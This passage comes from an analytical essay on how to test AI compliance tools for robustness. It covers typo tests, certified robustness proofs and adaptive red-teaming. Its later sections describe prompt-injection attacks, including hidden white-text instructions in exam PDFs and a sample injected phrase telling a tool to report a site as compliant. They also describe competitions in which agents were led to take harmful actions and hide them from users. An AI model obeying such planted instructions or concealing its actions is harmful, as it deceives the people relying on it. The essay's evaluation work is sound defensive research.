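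The draft includes both measures from the discharge example. A system counts as robust on one if its performance drop is below a threshold, and on the other if the percentage of failed test cases is below a threshold. The draft gives no number for either threshold. The organisation derives them from the task, the context and good practice, so a provider could still pick easy ones. However, the draft fixes the form of the test and the order of events, which prevents a provider from choosing the thresholds after seeing the test results.

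The draft's typo test, described in one sentence, is to randomly swap characters with their neighbours and observe whether the output changes. The draft takes this test from CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software. It does not specify how much of the text to alter, and it does not exempt numbers. Two laboratories could both follow the description, one swapping letters in 2 per cent of the words and the other in 30 per cent, and reach opposite verdicts on the same tool.

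The draft mentions deliberate attacks in passing in several places, but its instructions for measuring adversarial robustness are two sentences long. The tester sets a maximum perturbation size and counts how often the system gives a wrong answer within that limit. ISO/IEC name the Fast Gradient Sign Method and Projected Gradient Descent as ways to create the perturbations, along with techniques for tracing what happens inside a model. The gradient methods calculate how a tiny change in each input number would increase the model's error. The first then shifts every number slightly in the direction that increases the error, and the second repeats this in small steps.

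These methods suit images, because a tester can slightly raise or lower the numbers that make up the pixels. Letters can't be changed by small amounts in this way. Researchers have found ways around this, but the draft doesn't describe them or explain how to measure the size of a perturbation in text. The gradient methods also require access to the model's internal values, which companies that sell access to a closed model normally don't disclose. An agency that bought a tool built on such a model could run the draft's typo test but not the attacks the draft names.

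ISO/IEC (2026) opened the draft to public comment from 2 February to 27 March 2026, according to the Greek standards body. The Serbian standards institute lists voting on the draft as closed on 28 April 2026 (stage 40.60).

Publication alone would not give the standard legal force in Europe. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) lists the already published Part 2 of the same series as a non-harmonised standard that is optional under the AI Act. Part 3 would presumably have the same status unless the European bodies adopt it.

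### Swiss law exams with inserted characters

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few character-level tests on legal material. The researchers altered the questions but not the model's instructions, reasoning that in legal and regulatory work the instructions are usually fixed, while the documents may be noisy or hostile. The discharge model also has fixed instructions and may receive noisy or hostile documents.

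Their questions came from LEXam, a collection of 4,886 questions from 340 Swiss law exams, in English and German. They used 500 multiple-choice questions with four options and 400 open questions in each language. They tested a May 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A second Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded the open answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers. The perturbation inserted random characters.

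In English, the model answered 74 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly both with and without the inserted characters. Its average grade on the open questions fell from 4.14 to 4.02. In German, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 51 to 47 per cent and the average grade on the open questions fell from 3.62 to 3.19. The German grades also varied more, with the standard deviation rising by 0.26.

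Accuracy in English did not change, but typos may still have changed individual answers, because new errors and lucky corrections can cancel out. The study gives no flip rate for this test. In German, multiple-choice accuracy fell by about 20 questions out of 500, and some of that drop may be chance. The difference between the languages is still a good reason to test a tool in the language of the documents it will read, so a Swiss or Austrian authority should not rely on results in English.

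Ioannou and colleagues also had software replace some words with others that fitted the context. This lowered scores more than inserting characters did, especially on the open questions. But a replacement that fits the sentence may change the stated law or facts, so a lower score doesn't always mean that the model made a mistake.

The wording of the instructions mattered more than the inserted characters. In a separate test, Ioannou and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, classify clauses from online terms of service as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. They tried three versions of the instructions on 300 clauses in each of four languages. With the plainest version, the model often rated unfair clauses as milder than they were. In the final version, they told it to judge only the effect on users' rights and not to hesitate to choose a strong classification.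 Accuracy rose from about 44 to 66 per cent in English and from about 52 to 65 per cent in Polish, which gained least.

The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but a change of 22 points is much larger than one of zero to four. A certificate that names only the underlying model would not reflect the larger change. The test has to cover the tool with the exact instructions it will use, and if the deployer later rewrites those instructions, the new version is untested.

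### What a dose of 30 per cent means

Ioannou and colleagues describe the amount of alteration in two ways. They write in one place that they altered 30 per cent of the tokens, following the software's default settings, and in another that every character position had a 30 per cent chance of receiving an extra character. Under the second description, a question would be barely legible, and an unchanged score in English would be remarkable.

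The software they used, a free library called nlpaug, works differently. Its documentation defines the setting as the percentage of characters altered within each selected word. By default, the program selects 30 per cent of the words, up to ten per text, and skips words shorter than four characters. The source code confirms that the insertion routine picks the words first and then the positions inside them.

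In a question of 200 words, or about 1,200 characters, a 30 per cent chance of insertion at every position would add about 360 characters. Under the library's defaults, the program would alter ten words and insert about two characters into each, adding about 20 in total. If the study kept those defaults, it added roughly one-eighteenth as many characters as the second description implies. The result in English would then show that the model can cope with about ten damaged words, which is useful to know but much less impressive.

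The cap also weakens the test as documents get longer, because ten altered words are 5 per cent of a 200-word question but only 0.1 per cent of a 10,000-word contract. A provider that ran the default test on long contracts could report excellent robustness after changing almost nothing. LangCheck, another testing library, uses the same code but by default alters 10 per cent of the characters in a word and does not cap the number of words. It also does not insert digits, whereas nlpaug can, so an nlpaug test could add a digit to a four-digit flow reading and change the facts of the report.

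A standard should state how many characters per 1,000 the program actually changes and which kinds it may insert, because requiring "a 30 per cent typo test" or merely naming a library does not specify a test. Testers should also publish a sample of the altered documents. Ten altered exam questions would be enough for anyone to tell whether the program had changed closer to 20 characters per 1,000 or 360.

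### Results on newer models

Newer and more capable models still lose accuracy when the text contains typos. Zhu and colleagues tested two models from 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, alongside older ones. The table shows average accuracy on four general tests of reading, common sense and arithmetic after the program altered one character in 10 per cent of the words.

| Model | Unaltered | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
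|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026), reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026), reasoning on | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 did worse on damaged text when it reasoned step by step before answering. Keyboard errors reduced its accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning and by 14.7 points with it. Its accuracy on clean text was almost the same in both modes, so a buyer who compared only clean scores would miss the problem.

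*Brittlebench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Typos and changes in spacing lowered even the largest models' scores by several points, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open models did. Among small models, too, good performance on clean text is a poor predictor of robustness to typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) describes a test of 41 open models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, but typos lowered its accuracy by nearly nine times as much as that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 1.3 points. Those figures come from a single random set of typos, so another set might change the ranking.

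Results on legal and grading tasks are mixed. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) altered multiple-choice questions from the same Swiss exam collection to resemble the writing of people without lawyers, and all three models they tested performed worse. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes an AI system that marks students' answers against set criteria, which is close to what a compliance tool does. Typing and scanning errors made its marks less accurate, but added hyphens and unusual characters made little difference. Look-alike characters did succeed in the homework study, which suggests that the effect depends on the characters and the task.

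Models have some ability to cope with altered characters. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) attributes robustness in coding and mathematics to a kind of internal clean-up, in which the model recovers the intended text without being asked to, though the paper does not trace this to particular parts of the model. Whether the clean-up succeeds evidently varies between models, tasks and even settings of the same model. A result for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off is therefore not evidence about GPT-5.4 with reasoning on, let alone about a different model the provider installs later.

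### A failure rate set by regulators

In *Bounding the Black Box* (April 2026), Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem propose that a public authority, rather than the provider, set the pass mark. Before any test begins, the authority would fix the highest acceptable probability of failure, *δ*, and the range of input changes the system must withstand, *ε*. The developer would then have to show that the failure rate within that range is no higher than *δ*.

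Levy and Perl compare choosing *δ* to setting a speed limit. Engineers can estimate how many accidents a limit will cause, but how many to accept is a political question. Aviation regulators accept a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour that a critical function will fail. Levy and Perl found no comparable number for AI in EU, Chinese or US rules. For China, they looked at regulations from 2022 and 2023, so they would have missed a pass mark in a national technical standard.

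The measurement uses a method called RoMA, in which a program makes many random changes to each test input within the permitted range and records the model's confidence in its leading wrong answer after each change. If those scores follow a bell curve, perhaps after rescaling, the program can calculate how often a random change would push that confidence past a set level. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many inputs of the same type and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if this upper bound is no higher than *δ*. The tester can run the method without the model's internal values, but needs its confidence scores, which not every commercial service supplies.

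When a program changes random characters in text for a language model, the scores often do not follow a bell curve, and RoMA's formal statistical assurance no longer holds. The estimates can still be close. In one check against an exhaustive count, RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44 and 93.94 per cent, and the true values were 94.61 and 93.84. Levy and Perl suggest redefining the changes until the curve fits, for example by replacing words with others of similar meaning instead of altering characters. That would be a mistake for a compliance tool, because the test would then be chosen to suit the mathematics rather than to reflect what scanners and factories do to documents.

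A simpler count of failures would avoid the problem and keep the more valuable half of the proposal, which is that one body sets the limit and another has to meet it. The limit would have to be realistic, because by the inequality Levy and Perl use, a margin of one in a billion would require about 2 × 10¹⁸ test documents, while one percentage point would require about 23,000.

They explicitly leave malicious attacks out of scope, and their formula for combining risks shows why this matters. The authority divides the possible conditions into types, gives each a weight *w* for how often it occurs, and multiplies it by the failure rate *p* under that condition. The system passes if

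*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … ≤ *δ*.

Suppose that 20 per cent of discharge reports have scanning damage and the model fails on 2 per cent of those, while 30 per cent have typos and it fails on 0.5 per cent of those. Only 0.1 per cent of reports contain look-alike characters, but the model fails on 60 per cent of them. If it makes no errors on the remaining reports, its overall failure rate is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.61 per cent, which is below a limit of 1 per cent. This total weights each condition by how often it arises by chance, but a factory with something to hide can put look-alike characters in every report, and the failure rate for that factory is then 60 per cent.

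### Random noise, and training for the test

The same objection applies to every test that makes random changes. A factory can also use methods that no typo test includes, such as an invisible paragraph or a false reading. Passing a test of random typos is therefore far too little evidence, on its own, to certify a tool as adversarially robust.

Critics can add that a provider will train for any test it knows in advance. If the standard specifies swapped letters, the provider can train its model on reports with swapped letters and leave it weak against other errors. In the table, with reasoning off, GPT-5.4 lost 5.0 points to swapped letters and 9.3 to keyboard errors, while Qwen3.5-9B lost more to swapped letters. A standard that used only the swap test from the ISO/IEC draft would miss GPT-5.4's larger loss to keyboard errors.

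Defenders of fixed tests can accept most of this, because a fixed test is more informative when a tool fails than when it passes. An attacker who can search for the worst change of a given kind will do at least as well as a program that picks such changes at random, so the failure rate on random changes is a minimum for what that attacker could achieve. If random typos make the discharge model miss 10 per cent of breaches, testers can judge it unfit for use without hiring skilled attackers.

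The tests also cost little to run. Applying five kinds of change at three doses, with three random draws each, to 1,000 reports would produce 45,000 altered versions, which a computer can process without anyone reading them. The agency can repeat the same test whenever the provider updates the model, and a rival laboratory can check the result, neither of which is easy when a test depends on particular people's skill.

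Training for the test is a smaller problem if the standard publishes the kinds of change and the doses but the tester keeps the documents and random draws secret until the test is over. Such training can even be welcome. A provider that knows the test includes invisible characters will probably write a few lines of code to remove them before the model reads the report, which also blocks real attacks that use them. For reports in English, the pass mark for zero-width characters could reasonably be no flips. Some other scripts use these characters legitimately, so the rule would need exceptions. Typos have no equally simple remedy, so a standard would have to tolerate some failures on them.

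Typo tests would be worth requiring even if no attacker ever used a typo. Lou and Shin point out that about three-quarters of the roughly 20 million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. They also note that the people who write the least polished documents are the least able to notice when an AI system has misread them. In the discharge example, the ten clean reports that the model wrongly flagged came from factories that had made typing errors but had done nothing else wrong.

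## The case for mathematical guarantees of robustness

A fixed test covers only a sample of altered documents, so an attacker can always use an alteration that the tester never tried. A robustness guarantee is a proof that the tool's output will stay the same under every change up to a stated size, including untested changes.

Supporters of guarantees point to the failure of defences that had only passed tests. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, recall that a leading machine-learning conference accepted nine papers on defences against adversarial examples in 2018, and that other researchers had broken six of those defences months before the conference took place. Researchers broke another thirteen soon afterwards. A proof does not depend on which attacks anyone has thought of so far, which is an advantage for a tool that a court may use for years against parties who keep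 looking for weaknesses.

### Counting edits

Proving anything about small changes requires a way to measure them. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The unit can be a character or a word, so turning "42" into "24" takes two character edits or one word edit. A guarantee with a radius of *r* covers every text within *r* edits of the document the tool received.

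Edit distance is only a rough measure of how much a document has changed. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can be many edits away from the original and still mean the same thing. A single edit can also change the meaning, for example by altering a digit in a legal limit.

### Voting on damaged copies

RS-Del is a general method for sequences, such as strings of bytes or characters, and Huang and colleagues tested it on detecting malicious software. A developer can wrap it around almost any model that sorts inputs into classes. A program makes thousands of copies of a document and deletes each character in each copy with probability *p*. The model classifies each copy, and the tool's answer is the class with the most votes. Let *m* be the winning class's share of the votes.

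Now compare an honest discharge report with a version in which someone has made *r* edits. Imagine deleting characters from both with the same coin tosses, so that any character they share survives in both or disappears from both. With probability *p*ʳ, the deletions remove every character on which the two versions differ. The damaged copies are then identical, and the model gives them the same class. The votes can differ only in the remaining cases, which have probability 1 − *p*ʳ. Even if the winning class lost every one of those votes, its share would still be at least

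*m* − (1 − *p*ʳ).

With two classes, pass and flag, the answer can't change while this share is above one half, which means that *p*ʳ must be greater than 1.5 − *m*. Taking logarithms reverses the inequality, because log *p* is negative, and gives the limit

*r* ≤ log(1.5 − *m*) / log(*p*).

Huang and colleagues prove the same lower limit on the share with a longer argument, based on the longest sequence of characters that the two texts have in common. For a simple majority vote, their radius is this formula rounded down to a whole number. Their measurements also fit the formula. Even if every copy agrees, *r* cannot exceed log(0.5) / log(*p*), which allows 6 edits at a deletion rate of 90 per cent, 68 at 99 per cent and 138 at 99.5 per cent. On one of their two collections of program files, the median radii at these rates were 6, 68 and 137 bytes.

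The program cannot test every possible damaged copy, so it estimates *m* from a sample and uses a cautious lower figure. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95 per cent.

### What the deletions do to a report

If 99 per cent of the copies agree at a deletion rate of 90 per cent, the guarantee covers six edits, because log(0.51) / log(0.9) is 6.4. At the same level of agreement, the program has to delete at least 51 per cent of the characters to cover even one edit.

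If 51 per cent of the characters are deleted from the sentence "The average for March was 42 mg/l, above the limit of 30 mg/l.", a copy might read "Tavrg o arhws4 mlao h lmto 0m/". If 90 per cent are deleted, it might read "aeM2bi". Both digits of the reading survive in 24 per cent of copies at the lower rate and in 1 per cent at the higher one, so a majority vote can't depend on the reading. The model could still reach 99 per cent agreement by passing nearly everything, but the guarantee would then cover a wrong answer.

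Deletion reduces accuracy much less for program files. At a deletion rate of 99.5 per cent, RS-Del classified 96.5 per cent of the files correctly, against 98.9 per cent for the same kind of model without deletion. A typical file in that collection was about 250 kilobytes long, so more than a thousand bytes remained. Signs of malicious code presumably occur in many places in a file, whereas a legal document may state the decisive fact only once.

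Changing the voting rule could give an agency more protection at the same deletion rate. Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much as 582 by adjusting the share of votes that each class needs. If the discharge tool flagged a report whenever 10 per cent of the copies voted to flag it, a flag with 99 per cent agreement would withstand 20 edits instead of six. But a pass would then need 90 per cent of the votes and, at the same agreement and deletion rate, would not be guaranteed against even one edit. That would help the competitor who wants a clean factory flagged.

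### From program files to prose

In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) adapted the method to ordinary text and to more than two classes. Their formula compares the winning class with the runner-up, and for two classes it reduces to the one above. They deleted whole words instead of characters and trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on the resulting texts. Across five collections with average text lengths from 38 to 385 words, the median radius ranged from two to eight words.

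The eight-word radius came from a collection of satirical and genuine news. The program deleted 95 per cent of the words, leaving about 19 in an average article, and accuracy fell only from 94.2 to 92.1 per cent. Accuracy on film reviews fell more, from 93.5 to 88.3 per cent at a deletion rate of 90 per cent. Huang and colleagues explain that a review's verdict can depend on one adjective, while the signs of fake news are spread through the text. In this respect, a discharge report is more like a film review than a news article.

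The voting also took a lot of computation. It used 5,000 damaged copies of each text, 1,000 to choose the answer and 4,000 to calculate the radius. At that rate, an agency that received 1,000 reports a month would need five million model runs to process them. The model also has to be trained on damaged text, because models with ordinary training generally do badly on it. That is a problem for an agency that rents a closed commercial model and cannot retrain it.

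*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, which can usually spare more. This raised the average radius by more than 50 per cent over CERT-ED and an earlier method, with little loss of accuracy. The paper also reports that the number of altered texts inside the radius grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Judging by the CERT-ED results, each additional word edit multiplies that number by a million or more, so 30 orders of magnitude amount to only about five extra words. A standard should therefore require the radius to be reported in edits.

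A version that needs less computation gives up the guarantee for each individual document. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, run the full procedure on a few hundred sample texts in advance and use the results to set a threshold. Each new text then needs about 50 model runs to choose its class and one more to check whether it can be approved as robust. They prove that, on average, at most a chosen share of future texts, such as 5 per cent, will be approved after an attacker has changed their class. On short news items, the full procedure guaranteed 89.3 per cent of texts against one edit and 14.6 per cent against five. The threshold version, which covered insertions only, approved 70.7 per cent for one insertion and 4.5 per cent for five.

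They warn that the error rate can exceed the chosen limit in rare classes. Breaches are usually a rare class, so an enforcement agency would have the weakest assurance for the cases it most needs to detect. The method makes more sense as a filter for selecting documents that need the full procedure.

### Proofs from the model's own arithmetic

Another way to get a guarantee is to limit how far one edit can move the model's scores. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) do this with LipsLev, a method they present in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. If *g* is the gap between the scores of the winning class and its closest rival, and *G* is the most that a single character edit can change that gap, the certified radius is *g*/*G* edits, rounded down. They train the model so that *G* is never more than 1, so a gap of 2.7 protects against two edits. The calculation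 takes one model run, and its result is certain because it has no sampling error.

The limit on the scores makes the model much less accurate. It classified 74.8 per cent of a collection of news items correctly, compared with 94.8 per cent for the ordinary RoBERTa model in the CERT-ED experiments. For 38.8 per cent of the texts, the answer was right and LipsLev could prove that no single edit would change it. For two edits, the figure was 13.9 per cent. Trying every possible single edit, as many as 85,686 for one text, showed that 62.1 per cent of the texts were safe, so the proof missed many safe texts. But the exhaustive check took 29 seconds per text, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second.

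LipsLev works on a simple network with one convolutional layer, which reads a few neighbouring characters at a time. It does not extend to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues explain that a transformer has no fixed limit on how sharply its scores can change, and that a single character edit can rearrange the tokens it receives.

The international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2023) describes how to organise proofs of this general kind. It is Part 2 of the series whose draft Part 3 contains the typo test. The developer models the system's possible behaviour mathematically, states the requirement precisely and runs a formal method, such as a solver, which produces a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A counterexample would be valuable to an agency because it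 is an actual report that misleads the tool.

The standard distinguishes local properties, which concern variations of one test input, from global ones, which hold for all inputs. Local properties are easier to specify, and developers verify them more often. ISO/IEC give the example of a photograph of a car that the network should still recognise after any rotation of up to five degrees. A proof for one photograph does not cover others. Likewise, local proofs for 1,000 old discharge reports would not cover a new report, so the tool would have to calculate a new guarantee for each document, as RS-Del does.

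The standard also acknowledges that formal methods can be hard to scale. Text creates a further difficulty for one common technique, which tracks the range of values each number in the network could take. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that if any character may change at any position, the ranges include every text of that length, and that insertions also change the length. Earlier researchers therefore restricted their proofs to replacements from short lists of synonyms or neighbouring keys.

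### A limit on the risk from a named attack

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *PROSAC*, prove a weaker guarantee about how often an attack succeeds. They define a model's risk as the share of inputs that it gets right until the attack makes it wrong. The method's first parameter, *α*, is the highest acceptable risk. The second, *ζ*, is the highest acceptable chance of declaring the model safe when its risk is above *α*. The parameter *α* resembles the failure limit that Levy and Perl want regulators to set, except that here an attacker chooses the changes.

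The tester chooses an attack, sets the maximum size of the change to each input and runs the attack on a fresh sample of inputs. Attacks have settings, such as how many steps to take, and a real attacker could choose any of them. The tester therefore declares the model safe only if the evidence rules out a risk above *α* under the worst setting. An algorithm searches for that setting without trying every one.

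With *α* at 5 per cent and *ζ* at 1 per cent, the simplest exact calculation requires 90 documents on which the attack never succeeds, because 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. If the attack succeeds even once, the tester needs a larger sample. The sample should consist only of reports that show a breach, because clean reports would dilute the measured risk just as they dilute a fall in accuracy.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and present it as a way to meet laws that require measured resilience, such as the EU's AI Act. It would improve on a bare percentage because it gives the probability that the tester is wrong. But it covers only the named attack at the chosen size, so it doesn't protect against unknown attacks. That protection was the main reason for wanting a proof.

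### Models and documents within reach in late 2026

Guarantees against insertions and deletions exist for small models and short texts. CERT-ED, AdaptDel and the lower-compute method of Zargarbashi and colleagues all use RoBERTa, whose base version has about 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The texts are news items, reviews and emails, typically no more than a few hundred words long. RS-Del has handled much longer inputs, but they were program files.

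Work on large language models covers other kinds of change. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, replace random words with synonyms, discard the versions whose meaning has changed and take a vote. Their guarantee covers a limited number of word substitutions but no insertions. It applies only to a shortened text, from which a language model has removed the words it ranks as unimportant. Changing one word in the full document could alter that ranking and so change several words in the shortened text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, but with noise added to images rather than text.

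No guarantee against inserted characters or words appears to exist yet for a large language model that reads a complete contract or court filing. Greater computing power would make voting more practical, but the text would still be damaged. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) warns that random changes to characters can easily destroy a text's meaning before the radius becomes large enough to be useful. Longer documents only partly avoid this problem. Deleting 95 per cent of a 10,000-word contract leaves 500 words, enough to recognise a lease, but any particular clause will be illegible in almost every copy.

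### Whether a guarantee amounts to security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". The criticism comes from inside the field, since one of the paper's four authors, Benjamin Rubinstein, also worked on RS-Del, CERT-ED and AdaptDel.

Their main argument is that a guarantee measures how far an input is from the nearest one with a different output, not whether the current output is right. If a factory has already altered its report so that a breach passes, the altered report can also have a guarantee, which shows only that a few more edits would not undo the pass.

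They add that an attacker who can see the radius learns where not to search, so only trusted people should have access to it. They also fear that users who hear the word "guaranteed" will neglect other protections. They answer the claim that partial protection is better than none by arguing that a false sense of security can leave an organisation worse off.

Zargarbashi and colleagues best answer the main argument by measuring from the document that arrives. Suppose the agency receives a factory's report, and the tool's guarantee for that report covers six edits. If the factory made no more than six edits to an honest original, the guarantee also covers the original, so the tool would have given it the same answer. An attack of up to six edits therefore either leaves the tool's answer unchanged or produces a report whose guarantee covers fewer than six edits, and the agency can send reports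 with these smaller guarantees to a person. Cullen and colleagues accept that the output stays the same if the attacker is certain to stay within the radius the guarantee covers.

The disagreement then depends on whether anything limits the attacker to small changes. Someone who alters a photograph has a reason to keep the changes small, because people might notice large ones. A factory writes its whole report and can make six hundred edits as easily as six. If it set out to mislead from the start, there may be no honest original to compare the report with. For most compliance tools, then, Cullen and colleagues have the stronger case. The guarantee is more useful where the procedure limits what a party can write, as on a standard form with a remarks box that holds only a few words.

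### Why an inserted paragraph escapes the bound

Hidden text, the attack that courts have found, usually takes far more than a handful of edits. Each inserted character counts as one edit, so adding a hidden paragraph of 400 characters takes 400 edits. With 99 per cent agreement, a certificate covering 400 edits would require a deletion rate of 99.83 per cent, which would leave three or four characters of a 2,000-character report.

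Huang and colleagues derive a more generous limit for an attacker who can only insert characters. With probability *p*ʳ, the program deletes all *r* inserted characters, leaving a damaged copy of the honest report. If the tool would have flagged the honest report, at least half of those copies vote to flag, so at least *p*ʳ/2 of all votes on the received report must be for flagging. If only 1 per cent are, and *p*ʳ is above 0.02, the tool would not have flagged the honest report. At a deletion rate of 90 per cent, the guarantee then covers 37 inserted characters instead of six, enough for the 29 in "report this site as compliant". The 400-character paragraph would still require a rate of 99 per cent, which leaves about 20 characters of the report.

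Deleting larger units helps more. RS-Del can delete whole paragraphs, so that adding one hidden paragraph counts as a single edit. At a deletion rate of 30 per cent, about a fifth of the copies would lose the hidden paragraph but keep the one with the reading. If those copies voted to flag the report, the pass would lose its guarantee. The factory can avoid this by adding the hidden sentence to the paragraph that states the reading, which makes the change a substitution. To guarantee the result against one substitution under a simple majority vote, the program has to delete more than half of the paragraphs, and the reading is then missing from most of the copies.

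## The case for red-team evaluation by attackers who adapt

A factory that wants the discharge model to pass a breach can try one trick, see whether an inspector turns up, and then try another. It has no reason to limit itself to random typos or six edits. In a red-team evaluation, skilled people or programs do the same thing before the tool goes into use. They know how the tool and its defences work, and they adapt their attack after each failure. The main argument for requiring these adaptive attacks is that defences which did well on fixed tests have repeatedly failed once somebody designed an attack for them.

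### Defences that had passed fixed tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences for language models. Most aim to stop injected instructions, and the rest aim to stop users from getting harmful content. The developers had mostly reported near-zero attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts, or of attacked cases, in which the system gives the output the attacker wants. Nasr and colleagues reached more than 90 per cent against most of the defences.

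The researchers could improve an attack in four ways: calculating changes from the model's internal values, training an attacking model by trial and error, having a language model rewrite the most promising attempts, or holding an online competition, which drew more than 500 people. For each defence, they chose the method they expected to work best.

Two of the defences add wording around a document, either to mark out the text the model can trust or to repeat the user's task. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. Against a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks, fixed attacks succeeded 2 per cent of the time and adaptive attacks 96 per cent. Four others use a separate detector to screen text for attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three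 of them and 71 per cent against the fourth.

The results for added wording are a warning to courts that rely on protective instructions, as Brazil's STJ says it does. Such instructions may well stop the commands lawyers have tried so far, but that is weak evidence that they would stop a lawyer who keeps adjusting the text.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. An agency needs to know both, since few factories will spend as much on an attack as a research team.

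The US government had already seen a similar jump in January 2025. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting injected instructions, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on a random set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings they weren't designed for. A factory could use the same method, developing an attack by testing it on old reports and then using it in next month's.

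### Instructions hidden in exam files

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tested a model that gives a verdict on a file, which is closer to a compliance tool. They made PDF exam papers with sums such as 1 + 2, and put a sentence at the top telling any language model to skip the question and give a particular answer. This sentence was in black type in some files and white in others.

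GPT-4o followed the added sentence in both black and white text. DeepSeek-V3 usually followed the black text and ignored the white. Gemini 2.5 Flash also usually followed the black text, but it made mistakes even on files with no added sentence, so its results are harder to interpret. Three models that reason before answering resisted the white text almost completely, but black text still misled two of them, DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro on true-or-false ones. The experiment used only four exam papers of one or two sums each, so it shows that models can be misled this way but does not give a useful estimate of how often.

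Guo and colleagues then added a short warning to ignore any instructions in the file that would lead to a wrong answer. With the warning, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered every question correctly in the reported cases. But the attack was one fixed sentence, and nobody rewrote it to get round the warning. A provider that stopped at this test would record a complete defence against hidden text without having tested it against an attacker who adapts.

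When the researchers gave the models screenshots of two of the files, none of the models detected the white text. A red team therefore has to attack the complete tool, including the software that extracts the text.

### Injected instructions and the models of 2026

The largest public test is a competition that the security company Gray Swan runs with government institutes and AI developers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, a participant had to make the model both take a harmful action and hide it from the user. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* explains that many models now resist the known attacks in fixed tests, but a competition shows what determined people can still find.

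Participants found at least one successful attack on every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This rate can make a model look safer than it is, because it includes beginners' failed attempts. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent). In a separate test on coding tasks, an automated adaptive attacker succeeded against the same model 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026).

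Newer models are much better at resisting known attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 attacks from the competitions. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2 per cent against the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate for most other companies' models was between 24 and 53 per cent.

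But nobody designed those attacks for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on many models, and Anthropic left out models that competitors had targeted, because models usually do worse against attacks tailored to them. The benchmark is therefore a fixed test, although a difficult one that Gray Swan regularly updates. Gray Swan reran the competition repeatedly up to August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted an attack success rate of 2.0 per cent against Claude Opus 5 with 15 attempts. By September, after Gray Swan had added attacks and scenarios and the set-up had changed, the figure for the same model was 4.8 per cent.

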